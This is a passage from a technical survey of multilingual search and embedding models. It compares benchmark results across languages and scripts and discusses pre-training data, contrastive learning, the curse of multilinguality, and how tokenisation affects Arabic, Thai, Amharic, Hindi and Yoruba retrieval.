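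Shah, Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *One Instruction Does Not Fit All*, found a similar order with an unusual task. Each query describes a person, such as a retired schoolteacher interested in organic farming, and the system has to find the request to an assistant that is paired with that description. A language model wrote 50,000 such pairs in English, and a translation model translated them into 12 Indian languages. The best embedding model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, ranked the right request first for 31.9% of queries in Hindi, 23.9% in Assamese and 23.4% in Odia.

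Shah and colleagues attribute the differences to how much text the models trained on in each language, but poorer machine translation into Odia and Assamese could produce the same pattern. They also write that Hindi consistently scores highest, although BGE-M3 did slightly better in Kannada (23.9%) than in Hindi (23.4%). The test has no English scores for comparison.

### Arabic, Thai and pictures of pages

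Arabic and Thai show no clear gap in ordinary text search, where multilingual-e5-base beat MIRACL's in-language models in both languages, though those models were weak. *SEA-BED* (2025), a benchmark of embedding models for Southeast Asian languages, reports generally strong results for Thai and Indonesian on classifying texts and matching translations, and noticeably worse results for Lao, Burmese and Tetum, which is spoken in Timor-Leste.

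The gaps change when documents are images. Many organisations store documents as scans or PDFs, and some search models embed an image of each page instead of extracting its text. These models must recognise the script as well as understand the language.

*MIRACL-VISION* (Osmulski, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) compares visual search models with text models, using screenshots of Wikipedia pages in place of MIRACL's passages. The visual models were 12.1% less accurate than the text models in English and up to 59.7% less accurate in other languages. Because each comparison stays within one language, differences in difficulty between MIRACL's languages matter much less here.

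Newer visual models have closed much of the gap in some languages. In *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested a family of NVIDIA models on the same benchmark. The table shows nDCG@10 for an older model, GME, and for two of NVIDIA's. Scores can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Language | GME, 2 billion parameters | NVIDIA 3B (built on Llama 3.2) | NVIDIA 8B (built on Qwen3-VL) |
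|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.748 |
| Arabic | 0.489 | 0.525 | 0.786 |
| Thai | 0.356 | 0.473 | 0.670 |
| Hindi | 0.313 | 0.532 | 0.590 |
| Persian | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.529 |
| Swahili | 0.535 | 0.750 | 0.742 |
| Yoruba | 0.488 | 0.594 | 0.525 |
| Telugu | 0.089 | 0.233 | 0.190 |

From the first model to the last, the English score rose by 10%, the Arabic score by 61% and the Thai and Hindi scores by nearly 90%. English had less room to rise, but the other gains are too large for that to fully explain the difference.

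The 8B model has a higher average score than the 3B model but does worse in Yoruba and Telugu. The two are built on different language models, and the switch from Llama to Qwen probably improved results in Arabic and Thai but made them worse in Yoruba. An organisation that upgraded because of the higher average would make its Yoruba search worse.

Telugu is the clearest failure, with no model in the comparison scoring above 0.233. In text search on MIRACL, multilingual-e5-base scored 0.751 in Telugu. The two collections differ, but a gap this large suggests that the visual models can hardly read Telugu script on a page, however well they handle the language itself.

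### The puzzle of Arabic in VisR-Bench

VisR-Bench, a page-finding benchmark by Chen and colleagues, seems to contradict the good Arabic results. It covers 16 languages. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and each has one correct page in a PDF document. The table shows how often BM25, the text model BGE-M3 and the visual model ColQwen2 ranked the correct page first.

| Language | BM25 | BGE-M3 | ColQwen2 |
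|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.8% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Spanish | 60.3% | 58.2% | 75.0% |
| Danish | 54.4% | 64.4% | 72.3% |
| Japanese | 11.6% | 58.4% | 65.8% |
| Finnish | 50.1% | 56.9% | 49.7% |
| Vietnamese | 48.8% | 44.9% | 35.4% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 10.6% | 12.1% |

ColQwen2 was the strongest model overall, but it did much worse than BM25 in Vietnamese. BM25 found the right Vietnamese page nearly half the time, so this comparison points to a real weakness in ColQwen2.

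Arabic is different because every system failed. Of the 14 that Chen and colleagues ran without extra fine-tuning, none put the right page first for more than 15.3% of questions. The documents average about 18 pages, so if the Arabic ones are of similar length, random guessing would put the right page first about 6% of the time and in the top five about 28% of the time. BM25 had the right page in its top five for 21.5% of questions, and ColQwen2 for 27.2%.

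Results this close to chance from such different systems suggest a fault in the test. Software that extracts text from PDF files often garbles Arabic, which would explain why BM25 and the text models failed, but not directly why models that look at the page image failed too. GPT-4o may have written some poor questions from garbled text, but most of them seem to make sense, since it answered 75% of the Arabic questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it every page of a document. The page labels could also be wrong. Until someone checks the Arabic portion by hand, VisR-Bench is weak evidence of a large Arabic gap, especially as NVIDIA's 8B model scored 0.786 on Arabic screenshots.

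### Smaller languages and dialects

New models do not reliably work well in languages with little text. *Saidzoda-CA-EmbeddingGemma-300M* (2026) gives results for Google's small open model EmbeddingGemma in four Central Asian languages on Belebele, a test with the same 900 questions in each language and 488 passages to search. As released, the model put the right passage first for 51.7% of Tajik questions and 59.8% of Kyrgyz ones. Further training on Kazakh raised the result for Kyrgyz, which is also a Turkic language, to 66.4%, but left Tajik, which is closely related to Persian, no better at 50.4%.

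Uemura and colleagues report that EmbeddingGemma averages 10.6 out of 100 on Belebele in nine African languages. That is suspiciously low, since the same model reached an MRR@10 of 0.448 on the Amharic test by Alemneh and colleagues, which has far more passages to search. A missing instruction or a similar set-up error may be responsible.

*ALEE* (2026), the widest survey, covers more than 275 languages. It tests whether embedding models, when comparing an English text with one in another language, can detect small changes to the English, such as an added negation or two people's roles being swapped. It doesn't test search itself. Models did better in languages that are common in their training data and that their tokenisers cover well. The ranking of models also varied by language, so the model with the best average may be a poor choice for a given language.

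*ALEE* found the same pattern within a single language, Romansh, a Swiss language with several regional written forms. There is much less evidence on dialects in search. MIRACL's Arabic comes from Wikipedia, whose articles are in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Many people type as they speak, in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic for example, so the good scores for Arabic do not show how well search works for them.

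## What pre-training text does for each language

Few languages have collections of search queries with matching passages, but almost every written language has some ordinary text. Developers of multilingual search models pre-train the models on that text before training them on search. A shortage of text explains a good part of why search works badly in some languages, but the way developers divide training between languages also matters.

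### Predicting masked words

Pre-training usually begins with masked-word prediction. Software hides some tokens in a passage, and the model predicts each one from the surrounding text. Given "Ethiopia defeated Italy at the Battle of ___ in 1896", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "Adwa". The loss for each hidden token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. The text needs no human labels, because the hidden token is the answer.

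Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained a model called XLM-R this way on 100 languages, and several current embedding models build on it. The text came from Common Crawl, after filters for language and quality. The amounts varied widely:

| Language | Text (GiB) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 300.8 | 55,608 |
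| Persian | 111.6 | 13,259 |
| Arabic | 28.0 | 2,869 |
| Amharic | 0.8 | 68 |
| Hausa | 0.3 | 56 |
| Oromo | 0.1 | 8 |

Conneau and colleagues estimate that a model of this type usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text. By that estimate, Oromo has too little text for a model of its own, and Hausa has barely enough.

The XLM-R team sampled training text from each language in proportion to n^0.3, where n is the number of sentences in that language. Sampling in proportion to n would have made Amharic very rare, since English has 818 times as many tokens. If sentence counts follow token counts, the 0.3 exponent means English text comes up only about 7.5 times as often as Amharic (818^0.3), and each Amharic sentence comes up about 110 times as often as each English one. A higher exponent improved results in English and French and worsened them in Swahili and Urdu. The team chose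 0.3 because it gave the best overall average.

The same study comes closest to a controlled experiment on the amount of text. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia alone and then on the much larger web collection, and tested them on XNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Text | English | Swahili | Urdu |
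|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | Wikipedia | 84.5% | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| A separate model for each language | web | 86.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| One model for seven languages | Wikipedia | 82.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| One model for seven languages | web | 85.7% | 71.2% | 66.9% |

With a separate model for each language, switching from Wikipedia to web text added 10.7 points in Swahili and only 2.2 in English. Conneau and colleagues report that pre-training on the Swahili or Urdu Wikipedia did about as well as no pre-training, probably because those Wikipedias are so small. Web text also differs from Wikipedia in kind, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gain. These results come from XNLI, which is not a search task.

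Sharing a model with other languages improved Urdu's score by 5.0 points when it had only Wikipedia text, but by 1.8 points when it had web text. English lost accuracy from sharing in both cases. Text in other languages seems to help a language most when it has little text of its own.

### Contrastive learning on two crops

Masked-word prediction does not train a model to produce one useful vector for a whole passage. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (*Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, 2021) tested an English BERT model with only this training on a range of English search tests. On average, it placed 19% of the relevant passages in its top 100 results, compared with 64% for BM25. Further pre-training, also without labels, raised the model's share to 60%.

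That further stage turns any document into a practice search. Software cuts two random stretches, or crops, from the same document. One crop serves as the query and the other as the passage to find, while crops from other documents serve as wrong answers, known as negatives. In the English version, each document was 256 tokens long and each crop covered between 5% and 50% of it. The software also deleted a tenth of the tokens at random. The loss for a query crop q and its matching crop k₊ is:

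L(q, k₊) = −log [ exp(s(q, k₊)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, k₊)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, kᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the dot product of two vectors, the kᵢ are the negatives, and τ is the temperature, a constant that Izacard and colleagues set to 0.05. The fraction inside the logarithm is close to 1 when the matching crop scores far above every negative.

Suppose the matching crop scores 0.8 and there is one negative. If the negative scores 0.5, the loss is about 0.002, so the example barely changes the model. If the negative scores 0.7, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 0.9, above the matching crop, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore concentrates on negatives that score close to or above the matching crop.

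Training generally works better with more negatives, so the multilingual version kept a queue of 32,768 vectors from earlier crops to use as negatives. These vectors came from a copy of the model that changed more slowly than the model itself, which kept older and newer vectors comparable.

Crops are an imperfect substitute for real searches because they resemble each other in style, whereas a short question looks quite different from the passage that answers it. They can also overlap, which trains the model to match exact words, somewhat like BM25. Izacard and colleagues consider the overlap an advantage, and in their tests random crops worked better than an older method that removes a span of text and uses it as the query for the rest.

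Both crops are also in the same language, so the loss does not directly bring an Amharic question close to its English translation. Any such alignment has to come from the masked-word stage or from all languages sharing one set of parameters. The negatives may even weaken this alignment. If the queue mixes 29 languages equally, only about 1,130 of its 32,768 crops are in the query's own language, and the model could reject many of the others by language alone. Izacard and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

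### What mContriever gained

Izacard and colleagues' multilingual version, mContriever, started from mBERT and went through the contrastive stage on web text in 29 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Each language supplied an equal share of the training examples, so Khmer appeared as often as English.

Hindi, Urdu and Persian were not among the 29, although Persian has more text in the XLM-R collection than most languages do. The team had picked languages that were in both its web collection and its test sets. A language without a test set therefore got no extra training, and because nobody measured search in that language, leaving it out did not affect the reported scores.

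mContriever dates from 2021, and newer models have replaced it. It is still instructive because the study fine-tuned mBERT on the same English search data, MS MARCO, with and without the contrastive stage. The table gives MRR@100 on Mr. TyDi, multiplied by 100. Scores can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Language | BM25 | mContriever, no fine-tuning | mBERT, English fine-tuning | XLM-R, English fine-tuning | mContriever, English fine-tuning |
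|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.1 | 9.2 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| Arabic | 36.7 | 27.3 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 43.4 |
| Swahili | 39.6 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 51.2 |
| Telugu | 42.4 | 22.5 | 39.6 | 54.7 | 37.4 |
| Thai | 41.7 | 37.2 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
| Average of 11 languages | 33.3 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 35.2 | 38.4 |

The contrastive stage raised the average from 31.3 to 38.4. English gained only 1.4 points, while Swahili gained 13.8 and Thai nearly 20. Labelled English data covers much of what an English search model needs, so unlabelled text probably adds less for English.

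Thai may have gained so much because the base model was weak. XLM-R, whose masked-word stage used much more text than mBERT's, reached 38.5 in Thai without any contrastive stage, so most of the improvement was available from a better base model alone. The three models were also fine-tuned at different temperatures, so small differences between their scores mean little.

With the contrastive stage, Telugu's score fell from 39.6 to 37.4, but its Recall@100 rose from 89.5 to 96.6, so the stage helped the model find the right Telugu passage but not rank it near the top. XLM-R scored 54.7, far above both scores. Izacard and colleagues do not explain the drop in Telugu's score. Fine-tuning on Mr. TyDi's own questions raised mContriever to 90.3 in Telugu and 65.2 on average, a much larger gain than the contrastive stage gave.

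The models always searched English Wikipedia for answers to MKQA's translated questions, so scores are comparable across languages. Izacard and colleagues kept 6,619 questions with short answers and counted a success when the English answer appeared in the top hundred passages. After fine-tuning on English, mContriever succeeded on 75.6% of the questions in English, 70.0% in Spanish, 60.4% in Japanese and 53.3% in Arabic. For more than one question in five, it found the answer when asked in English but missed it when asked in Arabic.

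The contrastive stage narrowed the gap between English and Arabic from 30 points to 22. English rose only from 74.2% to 75.6%, while Arabic rose by 9 points. Text without labels or translations can evidently improve cross-lingual search, even though each training pair is in a single language.

### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model lets each one benefit from text in the others, but it also divides the model's capacity and training among more languages. Conneau and colleagues used the term "curse of multilinguality" for the point where the second effect outweighs the first. They trained models of the same size on increasing numbers of languages and tested them on XNLI. Accuracy improved as the number of languages rose from 7 to 15, especially in Swahili and Urdu, and then declined. The average was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

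Adding languages hurt larger models less. When the team widened the network, a model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7. An even wider model trained on 100 languages still performed worse, and the researchers attribute this partly to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens shared by all the languages.

mContriever shows a mild version of the same effect in search. Izacard and colleagues trained one version only on the 11 languages of Mr. TyDi and compared it with the version for 29. After English fine-tuning, the average MRR@100 was 39.7 for 11 languages and 38.4 for 29. After fine-tuning on Mr. TyDi itself, both scored 65.2.

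The average hides larger changes in individual languages. With English fine-tuning, moving from 11 to 29 languages lowered scores by 5.6 points for Thai and 4.1 for Swahili, but raised them by 5.3 for Telugu. Each language's share of the training examples also fell from one in 11 to one in 29. If both versions trained for the same number of steps, each language had fewer examples, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of this from that of limited model capacity.

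A later experiment separates the two better. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes language models trained on data that was always 40% English, while the number of other languages grew from 25 to 400. English performance did not suffer. The other languages did not necessarily get worse either, as long as the amount of training text in each stayed the same.

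The study did find that performance fell when training drew heavily on languages with very little text, where the added text was often of poor quality. This complicates the usual remedy of sampling such languages more often. Repeating a clean Amharic text may help, but repeating badly extracted or misidentified web pages probably doesn't.

### Room for 7,000 languages

In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of dimensions an embedding needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The curse is therefore not caused by a lack of room for many languages in a fixed number of dimensions, which would have been hard to escape.

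The proof starts from an ideal space for one language, in which each concept c has a vector z_c of length 1. A "perfect" multilingual space has to meet three conditions:

- Within each language, similarities between concepts have the same order as in the ideal space.
- A concept is closer to its translation in any language than to any other concept in any language.
- No two distinct points are closer than a fixed limit. Without this rule, every translation could sit on exactly the same point, and the problem would be trivial.

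Bafna and colleagues build such a space by giving each language ℓ a short vector u_ℓ and attaching it to every concept. The embedding of concept c in language ℓ is z_c followed by u_ℓ, scaled back to length 1. If the language vectors also have length 1, the similarity between concept c in language ℓ and concept d in language m is:

( cos(z_c, z_d) + cos(u_ℓ, u_m) ) / 2

Within one language, the second cosine is always 1, so the order of the concepts does not change. If the English and Amharic language vectors have a cosine of 0.95, the Adwa question and its translation have a similarity of (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975. A different English question with a concept similarity of 0.85 has a similarity of (0.85 + 1)/2 = 0.925 to the English Adwa question, so the translation is closer, as the second condition requires.

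The construction works if the language vectors are close enough that translations rank above text about other concepts, but far enough apart to remain distinct. If the most similar pair of concepts has a cosine of 0.9, language vectors with cosines between 0.9 and 0.99 work. The number of vectors that fit within this range grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed for L languages grow only as log L. Slower growth is impossible because the L translations of any one concept must all stay a minimum distance apart.

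Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, about as many as exist. The proof places 7,000 points at random on a sphere and calculates the probability that a given pair is too close or too far apart, about 3.3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the probability that at least one pair fails is at most 0.82. Because this is below 1, some arrangement has no failing pairs. The larger XLM-R model has 1,024 dimensions, so 30 more would be a small increase.

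The theorem concerns what vectors can represent and does not establish whether training will find such an arrangement from 8 million tokens of Oromo. It also assumes that all languages share one set of concepts with the same relations between them. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that concepts specific to one language would need extra room.

A space that is perfect in this sense can still lead to unfair rankings. Suppose an English and an Amharic passage have the same content, and each has a concept similarity of 0.8 to an English query. With the language vectors above, the English passage scores 0.9 and the Amharic one 0.875. A slightly less relevant English passage, with a concept similarity of 0.76, scores 0.88 and also ranks above the Amharic one. The space therefore has a language preference even though it meets all three conditions.

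Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of training and evaluation choices. In four of them, quality declined as languages were added. In the other four, one or more measures held steady or improved, and the evaluated languages generally kept the same amount of training text. This fits the results with the fixed English share.

The trained models did not resemble the construction. In the one setting where quality held up across all the training languages, language identity took up as much as half of the available dimensions, and the directions encoding language overlapped with those encoding meaning. These models are much smaller than the ones in use, so larger ones may behave differently.

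### The cost of adding languages

The theorem leaves open how much text and computing power a real model needs. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated this from 774 training runs on MADLAD text, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, or how well a model predicts unseen text in each language. To predict the loss for one language, they fitted this formula:

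L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text in the language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and it grows slowly as K increases. The last term is the loss due to limited text, and it shrinks slightly as K increases because training on one language helps the model with others.

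Going from one language to 50, with the same model size and the same text per language, multiplies the model-size term by about 1.54 and the text term by about 0.86. The curse of multilinguality is therefore mild in this fit, and enlarging the model offsets it more effectively than adding text.

Longpre and colleagues also calculated that serving four times as many languages without losing quality takes a model with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. This requires about 3.8 times as much computing as the original model. Four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would require 4 times as much, so a single model saves very little computing.

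This calculation assumes that every language supplies an equal amount of text and ignores the effect of repeating it. For Oromo or Hausa, neither assumption is realistic. Another formula in the study deals with repetition by counting "effective" text. If a language has U tokens of unique text and training uses D tokens, with D larger than U, the effective amount is:

U · [ 1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ ]

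As D grows, this approaches U · (1 + 1/λ) but never exceeds it. If λ were 1, a thousand repetitions would be worth less than twice the original text. Loss curves for Hindi and Swahili level off in this way after many repetitions.

The rest of the effective text comes from other languages, weighted by how much each one helps. In multilingual training, a formula that used only the language's own text explained 70% of the variation in loss. Adding text in other languages raised this to 98%.

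Longpre and colleagues tested which languages help each other by training models on equal amounts of text from two languages and comparing them with single-language models. A pair scores 0 if the two-language model needs exactly twice as much text in total to reach the same loss, which means the other language neither helps nor hurts. The score is positive if the model needs less text and negative if it needs more. The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others.

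English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. Help was often one-sided, so a language that benefits from English does not necessarily benefit English in return. Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner in the study. Urdu did gain on XNLI from sharing a model with six other languages, but XNLI measures a task after fine-tuning, and the gain was largest when Urdu had only its small Wikipedia.

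Developers can build a model for a single language by training it from scratch or by continuing to pre-train a multilingual model on text in that language. In one comparison, starting from the multilingual model was better until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The Amharic models of Mekonnen and colleagues had 300 million tokens of text, which would have to be repeated 480 times to reach the lower figure.

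That seems to conflict with the success of Amharic-only models in search, but Alemneh and colleagues fine-tuned their multilingual models on Amharic search pairs without first pre-training them further on Amharic text. A multilingual model with that extra step might do better than either kind they tested. Longpre and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, and it is unclear how much a lower prediction loss would improve search.

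### Does more text mean better embeddings?

*ALEE* is the broadest test of whether embedding quality follows the amount of pre-training text. It makes small changes to English texts and leaves their translations the same. In one example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" becomes "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". A model passes if it rates the translation as more similar to the original English than to the altered version. Random guessing would pass half the time.

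Software converts the English sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and generates a new sentence from it. The edits negate the sentence, swap roles, or replace a word with its opposite or a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". Another model then checks that the meaning has changed. The builders inspected 200 pairs from each of their three data sets and judged at least 99% valid.

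The models' average accuracy in a language rose with the amount of text in that language in XLM-R's training collection. Spearman's correlation compares how languages rank on these two measures, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.77 on a data set with 200 languages and 0.73 on one with 275, counting only languages for which the collection reports a size.

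For one model, GTE multilingual base, the developers have published the amounts of text per language for both pre-training and fine-tuning. Accuracy was more closely related to the fine-tuning data on all three data sets:

| Data set | Correlation with pre-training text | Correlation with fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 200 languages | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 275 languages | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 61 languages | 0.34 | 0.64 |

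These scores are an imperfect guide to search, because a model only chooses between two English texts, while a search system must pick a few passages from thousands or millions. The altered sentence is usually on the same topic as the original, so a model that can't tell them apart may still find the right pages for most queries. It would fail on queries like the one about whether a protest was *not* held. LaBSE, a model built to match sentences with their translations, ranked second overall, so the test may reward translation matching more than search ability. Every comparison involves English, so the test doesn't measure monolingual search in Yoruba or Amharic.

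The correlations also do not prove that more text causes better results. Languages with a lot of web text tend to have more fine-tuning data too, and the study does not vary one while holding the other constant. Many of these languages are European and share a script and much vocabulary with English, which should make comparisons with English easier. The translations in the test may be worse for small languages. XLM-R's collection is only a rough guide to what the other models trained on, since just five of the 14 encoder models build on XLM-R.

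The XLM-R experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the pre-training text and kept the languages and the test the same. But text cannot be the whole explanation, because Wolof scored higher than Hausa in AfrIFact. In ALEE, languages tended to score lower when the tokeniser split their text into more pieces, which may be a separate cause.

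## Writing systems and tokenisation

Tokenisers split some languages into more pieces than others, partly because of a shortage of text and partly because of their writing systems. Thai has no spaces between words, Arabic and Amharic can express a phrase in one word, and many languages allow several spellings of the same word. These features affect both embedding models and BM25.

### One question in five languages

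The table shows the Adwa question in five languages. The character counts include spaces and treat vowel signs as separate characters. Bytes are the units computers use to store text, and the byte counts here use the common UTF-8 standard.

| Language | Question | Pieces between spaces | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | When was the Battle of Adwa? | 6 | 28 | 28 |
| Arabic | متى وقعت معركة عدوة؟ | 4 | 20 | 37 |
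| Hindi | अदवा का युद्ध कब हुआ? | 5 | 21 | 53 |
| Thai | ยุทธการที่อัดวาเกิดขึ้นเมื่อใด | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| Amharic | የአድዋ ጦርነት መቼ ተካሄደ? | 4 | 18 | 46 |

A typical tokeniser cuts text at spaces and then looks up each piece in its vocabulary. WordPiece, the method behind mBERT, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. If the vocabulary contains "Battle", that word is one token. If the longest matches for the first Amharic word are የ, then አድ, then ዋ, it becomes three tokens. The Thai text has no spaces, so the tokeniser has to divide a single piece of 30 characters.

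Software builds a tokeniser's vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging pieces that often occur together, until it reaches a fixed size, such as mBERT's 110,000 entries. Suppose an English word and an Amharic word each make up one in a million tokens in their own language. In a collection with as much text in each language as XLM-R's training data, the English word occurs about 55,600 times and the Amharic word 68 times. If a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary, only the English word is included.

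Some tokenisers, including OpenAI's, start from bytes. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter takes three, so a rare Amharic letter can become three tokens. This probably contributes to the high Amharic token counts that Somide found for GPT-5.

Training tokenisers on equal amounts of text doesn't remove the differences between languages. Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026), in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, trained one tokeniser on an English Bible and another on a Chinese Bible, then ran them on the same 1,004 sentences in each language. English averaged 42 tokens per sentence and Chinese 71. A shared tokeniser for English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese averaged 59. Bible text is a poor guide to modern vocabulary, which may have hurt Chinese more than English. Models that read raw bytes need no vocabulary, but the Hindi sentences took 2.59 times as many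 bytes as the English ones.

### What extra tokens cost

When a tokeniser splits a word, an embedding model has to represent the word's meaning using pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Models that average their token vectors also give a name split into six tokens six times the weight of a one-token word.

Extra tokens also reduce how much text fits within a model's length limit. Many embedding models accept at most 512 tokens, which is about 12 English sentences or 7 Chinese ones at the averages above. For longer documents, developers must either drop the text past the limit, which no query can then match, or store the document as more passages.

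Higher token counts can also raise the price of embeddings. Kamalloo and colleagues report that in February 2023 OpenAI charged $0.0004 per 1,000 tokens, while Cohere charged $1 per 1,000 calls, regardless of the number of tokens. If OpenAI's tokeniser produced the counts above, Chinese text would have cost 1.7 times as much as the same text in English.

### Spelling and word boundaries

Arabic attaches short words to the next one. وبالمدرسة means "and at the school" and consists of و ("and"), ب ("at"), ال ("the") and مدرسة ("school"). As with Amharic prefixes, the software has to strip the attached parts before BM25 can match the noun. Spelling also varies. Many people type the name Ahmed as احمد instead of أحمد, or end a word in ه instead of ة. Software can map these variants to one form, but this may occasionally merge different words.

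Thai is written without spaces between words, so a program has to guess where each word begins and ends, usually with a dictionary. The string ตากลม can be ตา กลม ("round eyes") or ตาก ลม ("exposed to the wind"). Foreign names are especially hard to split correctly because dictionaries often lack them. A program could split อัดวา, the Thai spelling of Adwa, into อัด ("compress") and วา (a unit of two metres). A search for Adwa would then match passages about compression and length.

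Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, for example "Adwa ka yuddh kab hua?" BM25 finds no matching words in pages written in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Romanised spelling also isn't standardised, so "yuddh" (war) may appear as "yudh" or "yuddha". An embedding model can connect these forms to युद्ध only if its training included enough romanised Hindi.

Amharic forms many words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. From the root s-b-r come ሰበረ ("he broke"), ይሰብራል ("he breaks") and ሰባሪ ("breaker"). Each Ge'ez character stands for a consonant and its vowel, so changing the vowel changes the character. These three words share only the character ሰ, and cutting off prefixes and suffixes does not recover the root. Writers also often interchange letters that sound alike, such as ሰ and ሠ.

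### Hand-written rules and learned vocabularies

Lucene, the open-source software behind many search engines, has analysers that handle some of these problems with language-specific rules. In 2022 they covered 42 languages. In *Better Than Whitespace*, Ogundepo, Zhang and Lin (2022) ran BM25 on Mr. TyDi with text split in three ways: at spaces, by Lucene's analyser and by mBERT's tokeniser. The table gives MRR@100 for six of the 11 languages, with the number of articles in each language's Wikipedia collection.

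| Language | Wikipedia articles | Spaces | Lucene analyser | mBERT tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 656,982 | 0.183 | 0.368 | 0.251 |
| Finnish | 447,815 | 0.159 | 0.284 | 0.264 |
| Korean | 437,373 | 0.221 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Thai | 128,179 | 0.191 | 0.401 | 0.006 |
| Telugu | 66,353 | 0.343 | 0.528 | 0.067 |
| Swahili | 47,793 | 0.389 | none | 0.420 |

Language-specific rules doubled BM25's score in Arabic and Thai. Swahili had no analyser, and there mBERT's tokeniser did slightly better than spaces.

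Ogundepo and colleagues found that mBERT's tokeniser scored closer to Lucene's analyser in languages with larger Wikipedias. But Wikipedia size cannot be the only factor. Finnish and Korean have almost the same number of articles, yet mBERT's tokeniser reached 93% of the analyser's score in Finnish and 59% in Korean. It also did well in Swahili, which has the smallest Wikipedia of the languages tested. All four languages in which it did worse than splitting on spaces use non-Latin scripts.

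The choice of tokeniser may explain part of this. The team used the "uncased" version, which removes accents. The same rule also removes many vowel signs in Thai and Telugu, so different words can become identical. The scores of 0.006 and 0.067 may therefore reflect a rule designed for European accents more than the amount of Thai and Telugu text.

### BM25 on Yoruba

Kamalloo and colleagues list an nDCG@10 of 0.019 for BM25 on Yoruba in MIRACL. With 119 questions, that is equivalent to perfect results for about two and zero for the rest. *Efficient fine-tuning methodology of text embedding models for information retrieval* (2024) reproduces a table from the BGE-M3 developers in which BM25 scores 0.561 on Yoruba.

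The later BM25 run scored lower than the earlier one in 15 of the 17 languages that both cover, about the same in Thai, and higher only in Yoruba. Something specific to Yoruba must have gone wrong in the earlier run.

Another result from Kamalloo and colleagues supports this. They used Cohere's model to rerank BM25's top 100 Yoruba passages and reached 0.629. No question can score more than 1, so that BM25 run must have found a relevant passage in its top 100 for at least 75 of the 119 questions. The same run is unlikely to have left almost all of those passages out of its top ten, so the 0.019 probably comes from a different run. Kamalloo and colleagues took their baseline scores from the original MIRACL paper but reused search indexes from Pyserini, an open-source search toolkit.

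Pyserini's published commands suggest a cause for the low Yoruba score. For the other 17 languages, the BM25 command names the language, so Lucene applies its rules for that language. The Yoruba command instead marks the text as already tokenised by another program. If the first run stored passages as word pieces but searched for whole words, very few terms would match. This is an inference from the commands, and Kamalloo and colleagues do not explain the score.

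A milder mismatch between document and query tokenisation does little harm. *Multi-EuP* (2023), a test built from European Parliament debates, reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.150 when documents were split at spaces and queries by language-specific rules, against 0.142 when both were split at spaces.

Yoruba spelling may also lower BM25's scores, though it could not by itself explain a fall to 0.019. Standard Yoruba marks tones and some vowels, as in Ọ̀yọ́, but many people type Oyo. BM25 treats the two as different words unless the software removes the marks. HAKARI-Bench's *NanoMIRACL / yo*, a smaller version of the test, contains both kinds of spelling.

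The error exaggerates other systems' advantage over BM25. Cohere's model scored 0.762 when it searched the whole Yoruba collection, which is 40 times the faulty BM25 score but only 36% above the later one. *Extending English IR methods to multi-lingual IR* (2023) reports the highest of these scores, 0.827, for translating the Yoruba text into English and searching in English. All these scores are higher because the Yoruba collection is small, with only 49,043 passages.

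### Searching across scripts

Without translation, BM25 can match a query to a document in another language only through identical strings, such as names, numbers and some loanwords, and these are rare when the scripts differ. *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) tested this on CLIRMatrix, a collection based on Wikipedia. BM25 put the right document in its top ten for 31.4% of English queries with Spanish documents, 1.7% of Arabic queries with Russian documents and 0.0% of English queries with Chinese documents.

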